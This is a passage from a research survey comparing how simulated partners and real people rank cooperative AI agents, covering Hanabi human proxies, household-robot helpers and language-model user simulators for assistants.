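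The finished two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones, and scored 0 in at most 0.1% of games. The penalty was needed to keep them close to human play. In a separate experiment, an agent trained without it predicted 33% of people's moves, compared with 66% for one trained with λ = 0.3.

### Whose play the proxies copy

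People averaged 23.09 points in the two-player games used to train the proxies, compared with 15.88 in the BoardGameArena games. Pairs of experts in the 2022 trial averaged 23.14, so the proxies are probably much more like those experts than like the other testers.

The sample looks unusually successful even for players on hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, analysed 425 recent completed games from the site and found an average score of 18.52 points. They describe the Challenge's publicly released games as selected by score. Lost games appear to be missing from the training data too, because the lowest score in the full two-player dataset is 1, and a team that loses its third life should score 0.

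The released games seem to represent how this community uses conventions. Fukushima and Puphal compared the literal chance of failure with actual failures in different kinds of situations, and the pattern in the released games correlated at 0.97 with the pattern in their own sample. But both samples come from players who learned a published system. Fukushima and colleagues warn that their hanab.live games are "not a sample of casual play".

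An agent that ranks first with these proxies may therefore be a good choice for regulars on hanab.live and a poor one for beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the H-group system still allows plenty of variety, because players learn its many techniques gradually and combine them differently. But these players all use the same system, and most of the testers in the 2022 trial were not experts who would know such a system well.

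### A test that entrants can't rehearse

The proxies stay on the organizers' server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for one evaluation run. Their agent plays 1,000 games for a given number of players, and the server shows it only what a player at the table could see. The results go directly onto a public leaderboard.

This design addresses two problems that affected the Overcooked studies. Entrants can't repeatedly tune an agent with the partners used to rank it, and they can't withhold a bad result. They may train on the 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games that the organizers released, but not on the rest of the data.

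Keeping the proxies secret doesn't fully prevent agents from exploiting them, because an agent can still train with a clone that shares their quirks. The clone-trained agent in the 2019 Overcooked study may have done this. Hanab.live's records are public, so someone who ignored the data limit could build such a clone.

### Were the proxies like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues checked their proxies in several ways:

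- **Play with the plain clones.** Clones scored higher with proxies than with their own copies. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with its copies and 18.92 with two proxies.
- **Predicting moves.** In human games kept out of training, each two-player proxy's first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and its top four choices included that move 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' first choices matched 43% and 44%.
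- **Hint statistics.** People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token to spend, and the two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also knew about equally much about the cards they played.
- **One game, move by move.** The researchers judged that a pair of proxies followed the H-group conventions on 88% of turns.

The first check is not fully independent, because each proxy began as a clone and training penalized it for changing. Good play with clones therefore shows that the proxy kept their conventions, but not that the clones had learned those conventions correctly from people.

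Move-prediction accuracy does compare the proxies with people, but it is hard to interpret. A two-player game lasts about 66 turns, so a proxy's first choice would differ from the person's about 24 times. Many of those differences may be harmless, because several moves are often sensible. The BoardGameArena clone also predicted about 64% of moves, and so did Kantack's clone of himself, although he measured this on the same decisions he had used to tune it. These three clones were trained very differently but have nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a clone would rank agents.

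A proxy could also completely misunderstand an important convention and still match people on averages such as the share of turns spent on hints. Fukushima and Puphal found that people sometimes play a card immediately after a hint about a different card. For example, a hint may point to a card that can't be played yet, and the receiver works out that another card in the same hand has to go first. Such plays make up only about 2% of all plays in the Challenge's released games, but they fail 40 to 49 percentage points less often than would be expected from the hints' literal meaning.

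All four checks also used either human games or games among clones and proxies, in which both players had similar conventions. In the Challenge itself, the proxies play with unfamiliar agents, some of which make moves that are rare in records of human games. A person who hints at a card and then sees their partner discard it might stop giving such hints. The proxies take the game's history into account, which the researchers argue lets them adjust to a partner with other conventions. But a network trained on few examples of such partners may not respond to them as people do.

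The researchers write that the "ultimate validation" of the proxies requires direct play with people. Later work has added more agents but has not run that test. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, from November 2026, involved no human players, and it cautions against treating its scores as evidence of effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

### The leaderboard

The table gives the initial results. Three of the agents learned from the released human games. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that chose its moves from a written description of the game, with or without an explanation of the H-group conventions.

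| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
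| Clone alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For reference: best response to a clone of the full dataset* | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *For reference: the proxies with their own copies* | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The two-player ranking is a poor guide for choosing a three-player agent. For the eight agents tested in both games, the rank correlation is −0.05. DeepSeek-R1 with conventions rises from sixth of the eight to first, while the best response falls from first to fifth. Without the two DeepSeek agents, which played only 100 games each, the correlation is 0.49, partly because the self-play agent and the plain clone come last in both. Three-player Hanabi is a different game with different proxies, so the change doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong.

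Some of the two-player ranks are also close to ties. Fictitious Co-Play's average score is only 0.1 points higher than Other-Play's, and Other-Play has the higher median, at 19 against 16. This suggests that Other-Play either plays well with the proxies or loses the game and scores zero. If lost games earned points for the cards played before the loss, as in some earlier Hanabi studies, Other-Play would probably have the higher average.

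Luck in training adds uncertainty, because the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play entries each come from a single training run. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, four self-play agents averaged 13.60 points with the Challenge's bots, with a standard error of 1.54, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 3 points. That difference could change the order of third through sixth place.

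The best-response agent on the leaderboard trained with a clone of the small released sample of human games and came second to Off-Belief Learning. The same method with a clone of the full dataset would have come first with both two and three players, and its three-player score rose by nearly 7 points.

This result is the hardest to trust without a human trial. The clone used in training and the proxies used in testing came from the same games, so they probably shared some errors. In the 2022 study, a best response also scored very well with a clone trained on a very large dataset, but more than 6 points lower with people. Some of the improvement here is surely real, since a clone trained on more games should know the conventions better, but only a test with people could show how much.

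The Challenge's optional second part, in which agents predict people's moves, ranks the agents in yet another order. The clone on its own predicts best but comes last by score. The best response comes second by score, but only ordinary self-play predicts worse. Across the seven agents with both results, the rank correlation is −0.21, so an agent can be a good partner for the proxies without playing like a person.

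### Two tests based on the same conventions

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested 20 kinds of agent with two of the Challenge's bots and with the hand-written bot that follows the H-group conventions. Its main comparison covers 14 of them, leaving out six that used weaker language models. In its tests, the Challenge's bots averaged 23.80 points when playing with copies of themselves, more than in the 2025 paper, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be ranked together. The agents within this paper can still be compared, because they all played with the same partners.

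| Agent | With the Challenge's bots | With the hand-written convention bot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play guided by code from GPT-6 Astra | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6, different implementation | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Self-play with a bonus for varied moves | 11.64 | 4.41 |

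The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.67 across the 14 agents in the main comparison and 0.72 across all 20. The same two agents rank highest in both tests. They are neural networks that learned by self-play while following code written by a language model. However, the level 4 Off-Belief agent falls from third place among the 14 to twelfth.

A description of the conventions helped Claude Fable with the hand-written bot but slightly lowered its score with the Challenge's human-trained bots, even though those bots learned from games by players who use the conventions. This may be because the description covered only the beginners' level, which the hand-written bot follows strictly, while people mix levels and make exceptions. The human-trained bots may be more realistic partners in this respect, but the scores alone can't prove it.

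Among these 14 agents, cross-play between separate runs of the same method would have been an even worse guide. Self-play with a bonus for varied moves scored highest in that kind of cross-play, at 24.43, but lowest with the Challenge's bots.

### Off-Belief Learning and Other-Play

Off-Belief Learning scored 7 points higher than Other-Play with the Challenge's human proxies. People in the 2025 ratings study also rated Off-Belief agents higher than Other-Play agents and scored more with them. Cross-play between agents trained by different methods had ranked the two families in the opposite order, so the human proxies matched people's ranking better on this comparison.

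This is only one comparison, though, and a random guess would be right half the time. The agents also differed between the two studies. The Challenge used published Off-Belief networks but trained its own Other-Play agent, with a simpler network that has no memory of earlier turns. Such differences can greatly affect scores. The two Off-Belief agents in the last table both averaged more than 24 points when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores with the Challenge's bots were almost 5 points apart.

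In Kantack's contest, Cyclone, a best response to a clone, scored about 4 points higher with people than an Off-Belief agent did. The Challenge's two-player leaderboard has the opposite order, with Off-Belief Learning 1.6 points ahead of the best response trained on the released games. Here too, the contest and the leaderboard involved different agents and different people, so this doesn't prove the leaderboard wrong.

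A direct check is feasible because Dizdarević and colleagues released trained networks for their baseline agents. Scores for single games in the 2022 trial had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. With that much variation, a 7-point gap between Off-Belief Learning and Other-Play would be twice its standard error after about 15 games per agent. Reaching the same threshold for the 1.6-point gap between Off-Belief Learning and the best response would take about 270 games per agent.

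## Household helpers tested with programmed partners and with people

A programmed partner needs no records of human play, because its designer gives it a goal and a method for choosing moves. In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) built one for simulated household chores. They thought clones like those in the 2019 Overcooked study would not reliably finish complex tasks in homes where many objects are out of sight.

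### A planner in the resident's place

In Watch-And-Help, a program named Alice does a chore in a simulated flat, and a helper named Bob tries to get it finished sooner. The goal is a list, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Bob has to infer the list from one recording of Alice doing the same chore in another flat.

Unlike the ZSC-Eval partners, which learn to play from an invented reward, Alice plans. At every step, it does the following:

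1. It updates its beliefs about where things are. At first, every location is equally likely for every object, and a look inside a cupboard confirms or rules out that location.
2. It picks one arrangement of the home that fits those beliefs.
3. It searches for a good order of subgoals, such as putting a particular plate on the table, by trying out many sequences in simulation.
4. It works backwards from the first subgoal to an action that it can take now, and takes it.

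The search is short, so Alice's plans are sensible but not perfect. An added rule makes Alice close cupboards, as people usually do at home.

Eight people watched videos of Alice or a person doing chores alone and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each behaved like a human with the same goal. Alice scored 3.38 and real people scored 3.72 (p = 0.19). The videos didn't include a helper, so the ratings don't cover how Alice reacts to one.

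### Two studies with the same order

Twelve people then took Alice's place in 90 trials on 30 tasks, with three versions of Bob. One version used the same kind of planner as Alice. Another chose its subgoals with a learned policy and planned only the individual actions. The third used the planner but pursued a random goal. The main measures were the success rate within 250 steps and the speedup, which is

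speedup = (steps needed alone / steps needed with the helper) − 1,

so a helper that halves the time has a speedup of 1. Six other people did the tasks alone to provide the baseline.

The three helpers ranked the same with people as with Alice. People also rated each helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it, and these ratings were consistent with the scores. That agreement is less surprising than it would be in Hanabi, because a helper with a random goal is almost certain to get a low rating for knowing the goal.

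In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison without the recording, so the helper had to work out the goal during the chore. Their helper, also called NOPA, keeps up to 20 guesses about the goal and drops any that don't fit the resident's latest action. If it is unsure which table the plates should go on, it hands them to the resident. They compared it with a planner that acts on the single most likely goal and with one that pursues a random goal. Ten people took part in 40 trials, working alone in some of them, across ten tasks. The three helpers again ranked in the same order with people as with the program.

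The rank correlation is therefore 1 in both studies. A simulator that ranked the helpers at random would match people in both studies one time in 36. That figure overstates the evidence, because any simulator should rank the random-goal helper last, just as any should rank the self-play agent last in Overcooked. Without that helper, each study has only two helpers to rank, and random guessing would get both studies right a quarter of the time.

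The simulated tests also gave the eventual winners an advantage. In Watch-And-Help, the planning helper and Alice shared a planner. NOPA had a bigger advantage, since it predicted the resident's next moves with the same planner that controlled the simulated resident. People don't follow that planner, so NOPA could have lost much of its lead when helping them. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between its speedup with people and with the program (p = 0.40). With ten tasks, the comparison could have missed a moderate drop, but NOPA still ranked first with people.

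People and the planner behaved differently when the helper got in the way. In one example from the 2020 study by Puig and colleagues, the random-goal helper kept moving a wine glass to the dishwasher while Alice kept trying to put it on the table, and neither ever stopped. A person in the same situation finished everything else first and then put the glass on the table. The random-goal helper therefore had a higher success rate with people than with Alice. It had been far enough behind that the ranking stayed the same, but a similar underestimate could have changed the order of two helpers with closer scores.

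### Habitat 3.0 and the stubborn partners

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) used simpler scripts in a more realistic simulator. A robot and a simulated person have to move two objects to known places in a house. The researchers trained six kinds of robot helper and tested each with ten partners. Four partners followed fixed plans. One moved only the first object, another moved only the second, a third moved both, and the fourth stood still. The other six had learned their behaviour by training alongside robots.

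Two of the six helpers were then tested with 30 people, who did ten tasks alone and ten with each robot. One robot had trained with a single learned partner, and the other with three scripted partners, which moved the first object, the second or both.

| Measure | Single-partner robot, simulated | Three-partner robot, simulated | Single-partner robot, with people | Three-partner robot, with people |
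|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed, where working alone is 100 | 106 | 102 | 134 | 123 |
| Share of objects the robot moved | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Tasks with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The two robots ranked the same way with simulated partners and with people on two measures, speed and the robot's share of the work. Puig and colleagues conclude from this that simulation can indicate the relative order of helpers. But the robots' simulated speeds differed by only 4 points, while each robot's speed varied by 15 to 34 points from partner to partner. With people, the difference in completion time was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

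In simulation, the robots differed most clearly in how many tasks they completed, but that difference disappeared with people. A developer choosing by simulated completion rate would have picked the three-partner robot, yet people working with it took about 78 steps (8%) longer per task. Its advantage in collisions also disappeared with people.

The single-partner robot had a poor completion rate because it had learned to fetch one particular object and leave the other to its partner. When a simulated partner went for the same object, nobody moved the other one and the task failed. People saw what the robot was doing and easily adapted, either taking the other object or stepping aside to let the robot pass. Inflexibility therefore reduced task completion much more with simulated partners than with people, as it may have done with the cloned partner in the 2019 Overcooked study.

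### Robots controlled by language models

Later household studies use language models to control the robot and often the simulated person too. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) gave teams everyday instructions in simulated houses, such as washing the dishes before putting them on the shelves. The simulated person was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which read a description of the house and chose actions such as exploring a room or picking up an object. The researchers also recruited 129 people for trials, working alone, with another person or with a robot. They tested two robot planners with both the simulated person and human participants. One planner used the same large language model as the simulated person, and the other used a much smaller model trained on the large one's successful runs.

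| Measure | Large model, simulated | Small model, simulated | Large model, with people | Small model, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 3,295 | 3,229 | 4,268 | 3,443 |
| Tasks completed | 73% | 70% | 91% | 92% |

The small model ranked first on number of steps in both tests, but its lead was 2% in simulation, well within the margin of error, and 19% with people. A developer who looked only at the simulation could reasonably have called the two planners equal. Chang and colleagues attribute the small model's success with people to its speed, since it produces decisions 8.6 times faster. A person carries on with the chore while the robot computes its next move. If a simulated partner waits its turn instead, the delay doesn't hurt the team's result, so the simulation can miss how much speed matters to people.

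The two tests put the agents in opposite order by completion rate, but the rates with people differ by only one percentage point. The paper's text also swaps those two rates.

The simulation did correctly predict that a robot would slow people down. With either robot, people needed more steps than the 3,047 they needed alone. However, the simulation overstated how much of the work the robot would do. The large model did about 60% of the subtasks with the simulated person but 16% with real people.

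*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used rule-written partners, but in a kitchen game instead of a home. The game was a harder version of Overcooked in which teams make burgers in real time. One partner prepared beef, another prepared lettuce and a third assembled burgers. The paper's new agent, DPT-Agent, acts on hand-written rules while a language model revises them in the background. In the full version, the model also guesses the partner's habits. The researchers compared this version with one that doesn't guess and with ReAct and Reflexion, two common ways of running a language model as an agent.

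The researchers tested the agents with the scripted cooks in one kitchen. Then 71 students took part, and 68 provided valid data, 36 in that kitchen and 32 in another. Each student played two games with every agent and then ranked the agents by preference, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last.

| Agent, using GPT-4o-mini | Score with scripted cooks | Score with people, same kitchen | Score with people, other kitchen | Preference points, same kitchen | Preference points, other kitchen |
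|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT-Agent | 52.9 | 111.5 | 160.6 | 101 | 89 |
| DPT-Agent without guessing | 50.0 | 103.2 | 152.0 | 91 | 95 |
| Reflexion | 5.6 | 97.8 | 119.7 | 80 | 73 |
| ReAct | −6.6 | 99.0 | 115.0 | 88 | 63 |
| *Spearman with the scripted-cook order* | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These are the best figures for any rule-based partner here, and choosing an agent by its simulated score would have lost no points in either kitchen. Only Reflexion and ReAct swap places when ranked by score, and their scores with people differ by about one point. With only four agents, though, a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

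More seriously, some of the agents changed between the two tests. For the human trial, Zhang and colleagues gave ReAct and Reflexion hand-written rules like DPT-Agent's, so that they would keep acting while waiting for the model's output. This made the comparison between methods fairer, but it also made the human trial less useful for checking the results from the scripted cooks. In the same kitchen, Reflexion trailed DPT-Agent by 47 points with the scripted cooks and by 14 with people. The added rules may explain much of that change, and people's ability to do every job may explain the rest.

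The ranking with simulated partners also depends on the language model inside the agents. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini, the version of DPT-Agent that doesn't guess fell from second place to last. People played only with the GPT-4o-mini agents, so it's unknown whether the human ranking would have changed too.

### Realistic residents in recent work

In 2026, developers of household robots often have a language model play the resident, following written instructions. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answers a robot's questions but may not reveal exactly where an object is. *HODAgent* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona and an ordered list of goals, then checks separately whether the robot finished the task and whether it served the user well. These rules make a simulated partner behave plausibly, but tests with it may still rank robots differently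 than tests with people would.

*PACT* (2026) provides more evidence that its simulated residents are lifelike. Their profiles include personality traits, and real participants recognized the same resident from its behaviour more often than chance. The validation also compares the residents' intentions over a day with those that real people reported over several days. Like the videos of Alice, these checks concern what a resident does and wants, but a robot's rank depends just as much on how the resident responds when the robot makes a mistake, such as bringing the wrong cup.

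Human trials in this area can also be very small. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) tested a new agent against a baseline at navigating buildings through dialogue, with ten participants, all from the researchers' own group.

No published study seems to have built a partner on a theory of human cognition and then checked its ranking of several agents against live trials with people. Watch-And-Help comes closest. Its programmed partner, Alice, has limited knowledge, beliefs that can be wrong and limited time to plan, which are all standard parts of such theories. But the researchers chose the amount of planning for convenience and speed rather than from measurements of how people plan, and they did not vary Alice's limits to see whether a more human-like version would rank the helpers better.

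### Why a home might be easier than Hanabi

Household helpers may be easier to rank with programmed partners than Hanabi agents are, for three reasons. The goals are explicit, so a plate on the table counts as progress whoever put it there. The helper and its partner can work in different rooms, and the helper can save time even if the partner ignores it. They also need few private conventions, since picking up a fork has the same effect however the partner interprets it, whereas a Hanabi hint is of little use to a partner who misreads it.

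The results fit this explanation, since the programmed partners in both Watch-And-Help and Habitat 3.0 were least like people when the two players wanted the same object and could no longer work apart. But none of these studies tested the explanation by varying how much the partners depended on each other. The agreement could equally come from the choice of helpers, since two of the studies included a helper with a random goal, while the 2021 Hanabi trial compared two strong agents.

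The trials also made people more like the program. In Watch-And-Help, participants saw the exact goal list, had the same view and menu of actions as Alice, and were told to finish as fast as possible. At home, a person may not have decided which glasses to use, and may care more about a quiet evening than about saving 50 steps. Tests with a planner that has a fixed goal list might therefore predict how helpers rank in the trial but not how they would rank in that home.

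Researchers could test this explanation directly with PARTNR's tasks. Some can be done in any order by either partner, some have a required order, and some include steps that only the person can do, such as washing a dish. For each type of task, researchers could rank five or six helpers of similar quality, once with the simulated person and once with real people, and measure how well the two rankings correlate. If the explanation is right, the correlation should be highest on tasks that the partners can divide between them.

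## Language models as stand-ins for the users of AI assistants

Developers often test AI assistants with a language model in the user's place. The model receives written instructions to act as a customer, a student or someone drafting a letter, and the assistant has to help it finish a task through conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one instruction describes a shopper who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, or just the thermostat if the right keyboard isn't available. The agent can search the shop's database and change orders. It succeeds if the final database exactly matches the correct result and the user has received all the information the task requires.

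This is a coordination problem because each side has information the other needs. The shopper knows which compromise is acceptable, and the agent knows the stock and the shop's rules. As in Hanabi, the result depends on what each side tells the other and when. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, point out that real users rarely give all their information at the start, and many of their instructions emerge during the conversation. A simulated user that states everything in its first message makes the assistant's job much easier.

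### One agent with different customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the same τ-bench agent, GPT-4o (a 2024 model), with different models playing the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two other customer models gave 67.8% and 71.3%. A difference of almost nine points could easily reverse a comparison between two agents tested with different simulated customers.

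The researchers then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in four tasks each, drawn from a set of 18. To choose the set, they ran a simulated customer five times on every candidate task and took three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

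The averages are close, but the results at single levels are not. Tasks that the agent never completed with the simulated customer had a 30.8% success rate with Americans, and tasks at the 60% level had a 39.0% success rate. Seshadri and colleagues summarize such gaps as a calibration error,

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|,

where the sum runs over the six levels and w is each level's share of the human attempts. For the American participants it was 15.1 points.

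Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time. After those failures, the task would land in the 0% group, and the agent would appear to do better with people than in simulation even if the simulated customer were perfect. Running the simulation again on the 18 chosen tasks, while keeping the original groups, would have given a fairer comparison.

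Differences between groups of participants don't have this problem, because all groups drew from the same tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
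| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialect groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it reached almost 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 members. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

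The study uses only one agent, so it can test calibration but not ranking. The ranking of several agents could change if some handled a particular group of customers better than others did, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this happens.

A larger study has the same limit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. The researchers repeated the evaluation with a second agent to check their ranking of the simulated customers, but they did not use it to rank the agents.

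They also found that τ-bench's automatic check often disagreed with the participants. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss a wrong change, while the check may reject a sensible alternative solution. The check and users' opinions could therefore rank two agents differently even if real people took part in every conversation.

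### Nine assistants in SimulatorArena

SimulatorArena tests whether simulated users reproduce human judgements of several assistants. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on either a maths problem or a document such as an email, blog post or story. They rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in matching conversations and, under a separate prompt, rated how well the assistant had done.

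Dou and colleagues compared a simulated user that reasons before each message with versions that also had a profile of the real user. The best profile for tutoring described how the student interacted, including message length and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the profile also covered writing style and preferences about the text. With profiles, the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

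These headline figures come from 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of difficulty or type of document. The paper's appendix gives the figures per conversation and per assistant.

| What the ratings were averaged over | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, with profile | Documents, plain | Documents, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single conversations) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
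| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a developer choosing an assistant. For tutoring, both simulated users rank the assistants very similarly to people, and the plain one comes slightly closer. The published Kendall values imply that the plain one put 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as people, compared with 31 for the version with profiles.

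Weak assistants don't explain all of this success. If the simulated users and the people agreed on which three tutors were worst and disagreed only about the order of the other six, the correlation for those six would still be 0.89 with the plain simulated user and 0.60 with profiles.

For documents, the correlation of 0.37 is too low to distinguish from chance, but this is weak evidence against the simulated user because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar average ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average over 51 conversations would have a standard error of 0.21, so the trial could hardly rank those seven. The other two assistants were clearly worse, which is why Pearson's correlation for the same nine is 0.93. Simulated users did better at predicting the quality of the finished documents, for which the Spearman correlation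 across assistants rose from 0.57 to 0.90 with full profiles.

The correlations for single conversations are low partly because people rate the same assistant differently. When two people used the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of cases for the same document topic and 56% of cases for the same maths problem.

Part of the remaining error comes from GPT-4o's ratings and part from its behaviour as a user. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, the correlation across the 27 groups was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When it also replaced the people in those conversations, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.70, so it imitated students better than it imitated people writing documents. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) addresses only the rating error. It reports that specially trained simulators matched people's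 ratings of SimulatorArena's human conversations more closely than prompted models of every size tested.

The profiles may also make the simulated users seem more accurate than they are. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation had to match. One item describes how the user expressed emotions such as frustration, which may depend on how bad the assistant was. A new assistant would have no such conversations from which to extract profiles. Dou and colleagues also used the same ratings to choose the best of several profile designs for each task, which tends to raise the headline correlations.

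They later ranked 18 assistants using a fixed set of earlier profiles, which avoids the first problem, but they did not repeat that ranking with people. Llama 3.1 8B came 17th of 18 for its conversations about documents, although people had ranked it second of nine. Both rankings contained many near-ties, so the reversal may mean little.

### Two trials from 2026

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each talked with four assistants at once and ranked them. One was a standard version of Llama, and another had a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned the other two on people's earlier ratings of AI answers, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an adjustment for each individual. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, based on that person's background, values and stated preferences.

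The simulated users ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did: the individually adjusted assistant, the one trained on pooled ratings, standard Llama, and the one with the description in its prompt. The strengths estimated from simulated users had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with those estimated from people. In an easier version, GPT-4o read the real conversations and then ranked the assistants, but it swapped the top two. A developer who relied on that ranking would have chosen an assistant rated about 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale.

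The simulated users predicted individual rankings poorly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.11, or about 56% of pairs in the right order. The ratings each person gave in the same session matched their ranking much better, with a tau of 0.57, or about 79% of pairs. Averaging over 1,855 sets of conversations removes much of the simulated users' error, so they may help in choosing one assistant for everybody, but they are of little use for choosing the best one for a particular person.

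The four assistants were also easy to rank, because the length of their first answers alone would have given the human order, except for a tie at the top. Those answers averaged 355 characters for both fine-tuned assistants, 306 for standard Llama and 262 for the one with the description in its prompt. People and simulated users had about the same preference for longer answers, so the agreement Kirk and colleagues found may reflect this shared bias as much as the quality of the answers.

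*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants trained with simulated users. One assistant trained with a model told to role-play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers scored both, along with the original assistant, in new simulated conversations.

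| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In a separate trial, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the three assistants and chose the better response at every turn. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the original in only 50.6% of comparisons, although it had led by 20 points in simulation. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

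A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have seen a tie between the two trained assistants and might have picked the wrong one. Both fine-tuned users clearly ranked the right one first. But they also gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user about 12 points more than the original assistant, and people didn't notice that improvement. The scoring method may partly explain this, because Suh and colleagues used language models to score the conversations and had rewarded the assistants with the same kind of scores during training. The human trial also covered only writing, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

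### Reliance on an AI's answer

Simulated users can also stand in for people in experiments on how an assistant should word its answers. In a study called Rel-A.I., fifty people saw the beginnings of an AI's answers to questions from five subjects and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on 83% to 90% of answers worded confidently, 50% to 60% of those worded with moderate confidence and 6% to 15% of those worded doubtfully.

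In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same questions to several language models and compared the models' choices with these 15 published rates. The original records don't show which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings.

The models partly reproduced the main effect of confidence. In one test of four small models, three relied on confident answers at least as often as on doubtful ones in every subject, and the fourth never relied on an answer. Their rates of reliance were far from those of human users. One model relied on 66% to 93% of doubtful answers, and another never relied on more than 30% of confident ones.

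The models reproduced differences between subject areas much less well. For example, people relied on confident answers 6.8 points more often in college mathematics than in law. Mistral Small, the most accurate model in a second test, predicted such differences with an average error of 8.3 points. Predicting no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of 3.5.

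Qwen 72B's 15 rates had a high rank correlation with the human rates (0.87), even though they were wrong by 31 points on average. Giving every subject the human average for each level of confidence would produce a correlation of 0.94. The model's 0.87 therefore mostly shows that it distinguished confident from doubtful wording, which a developer could have predicted without a simulation.

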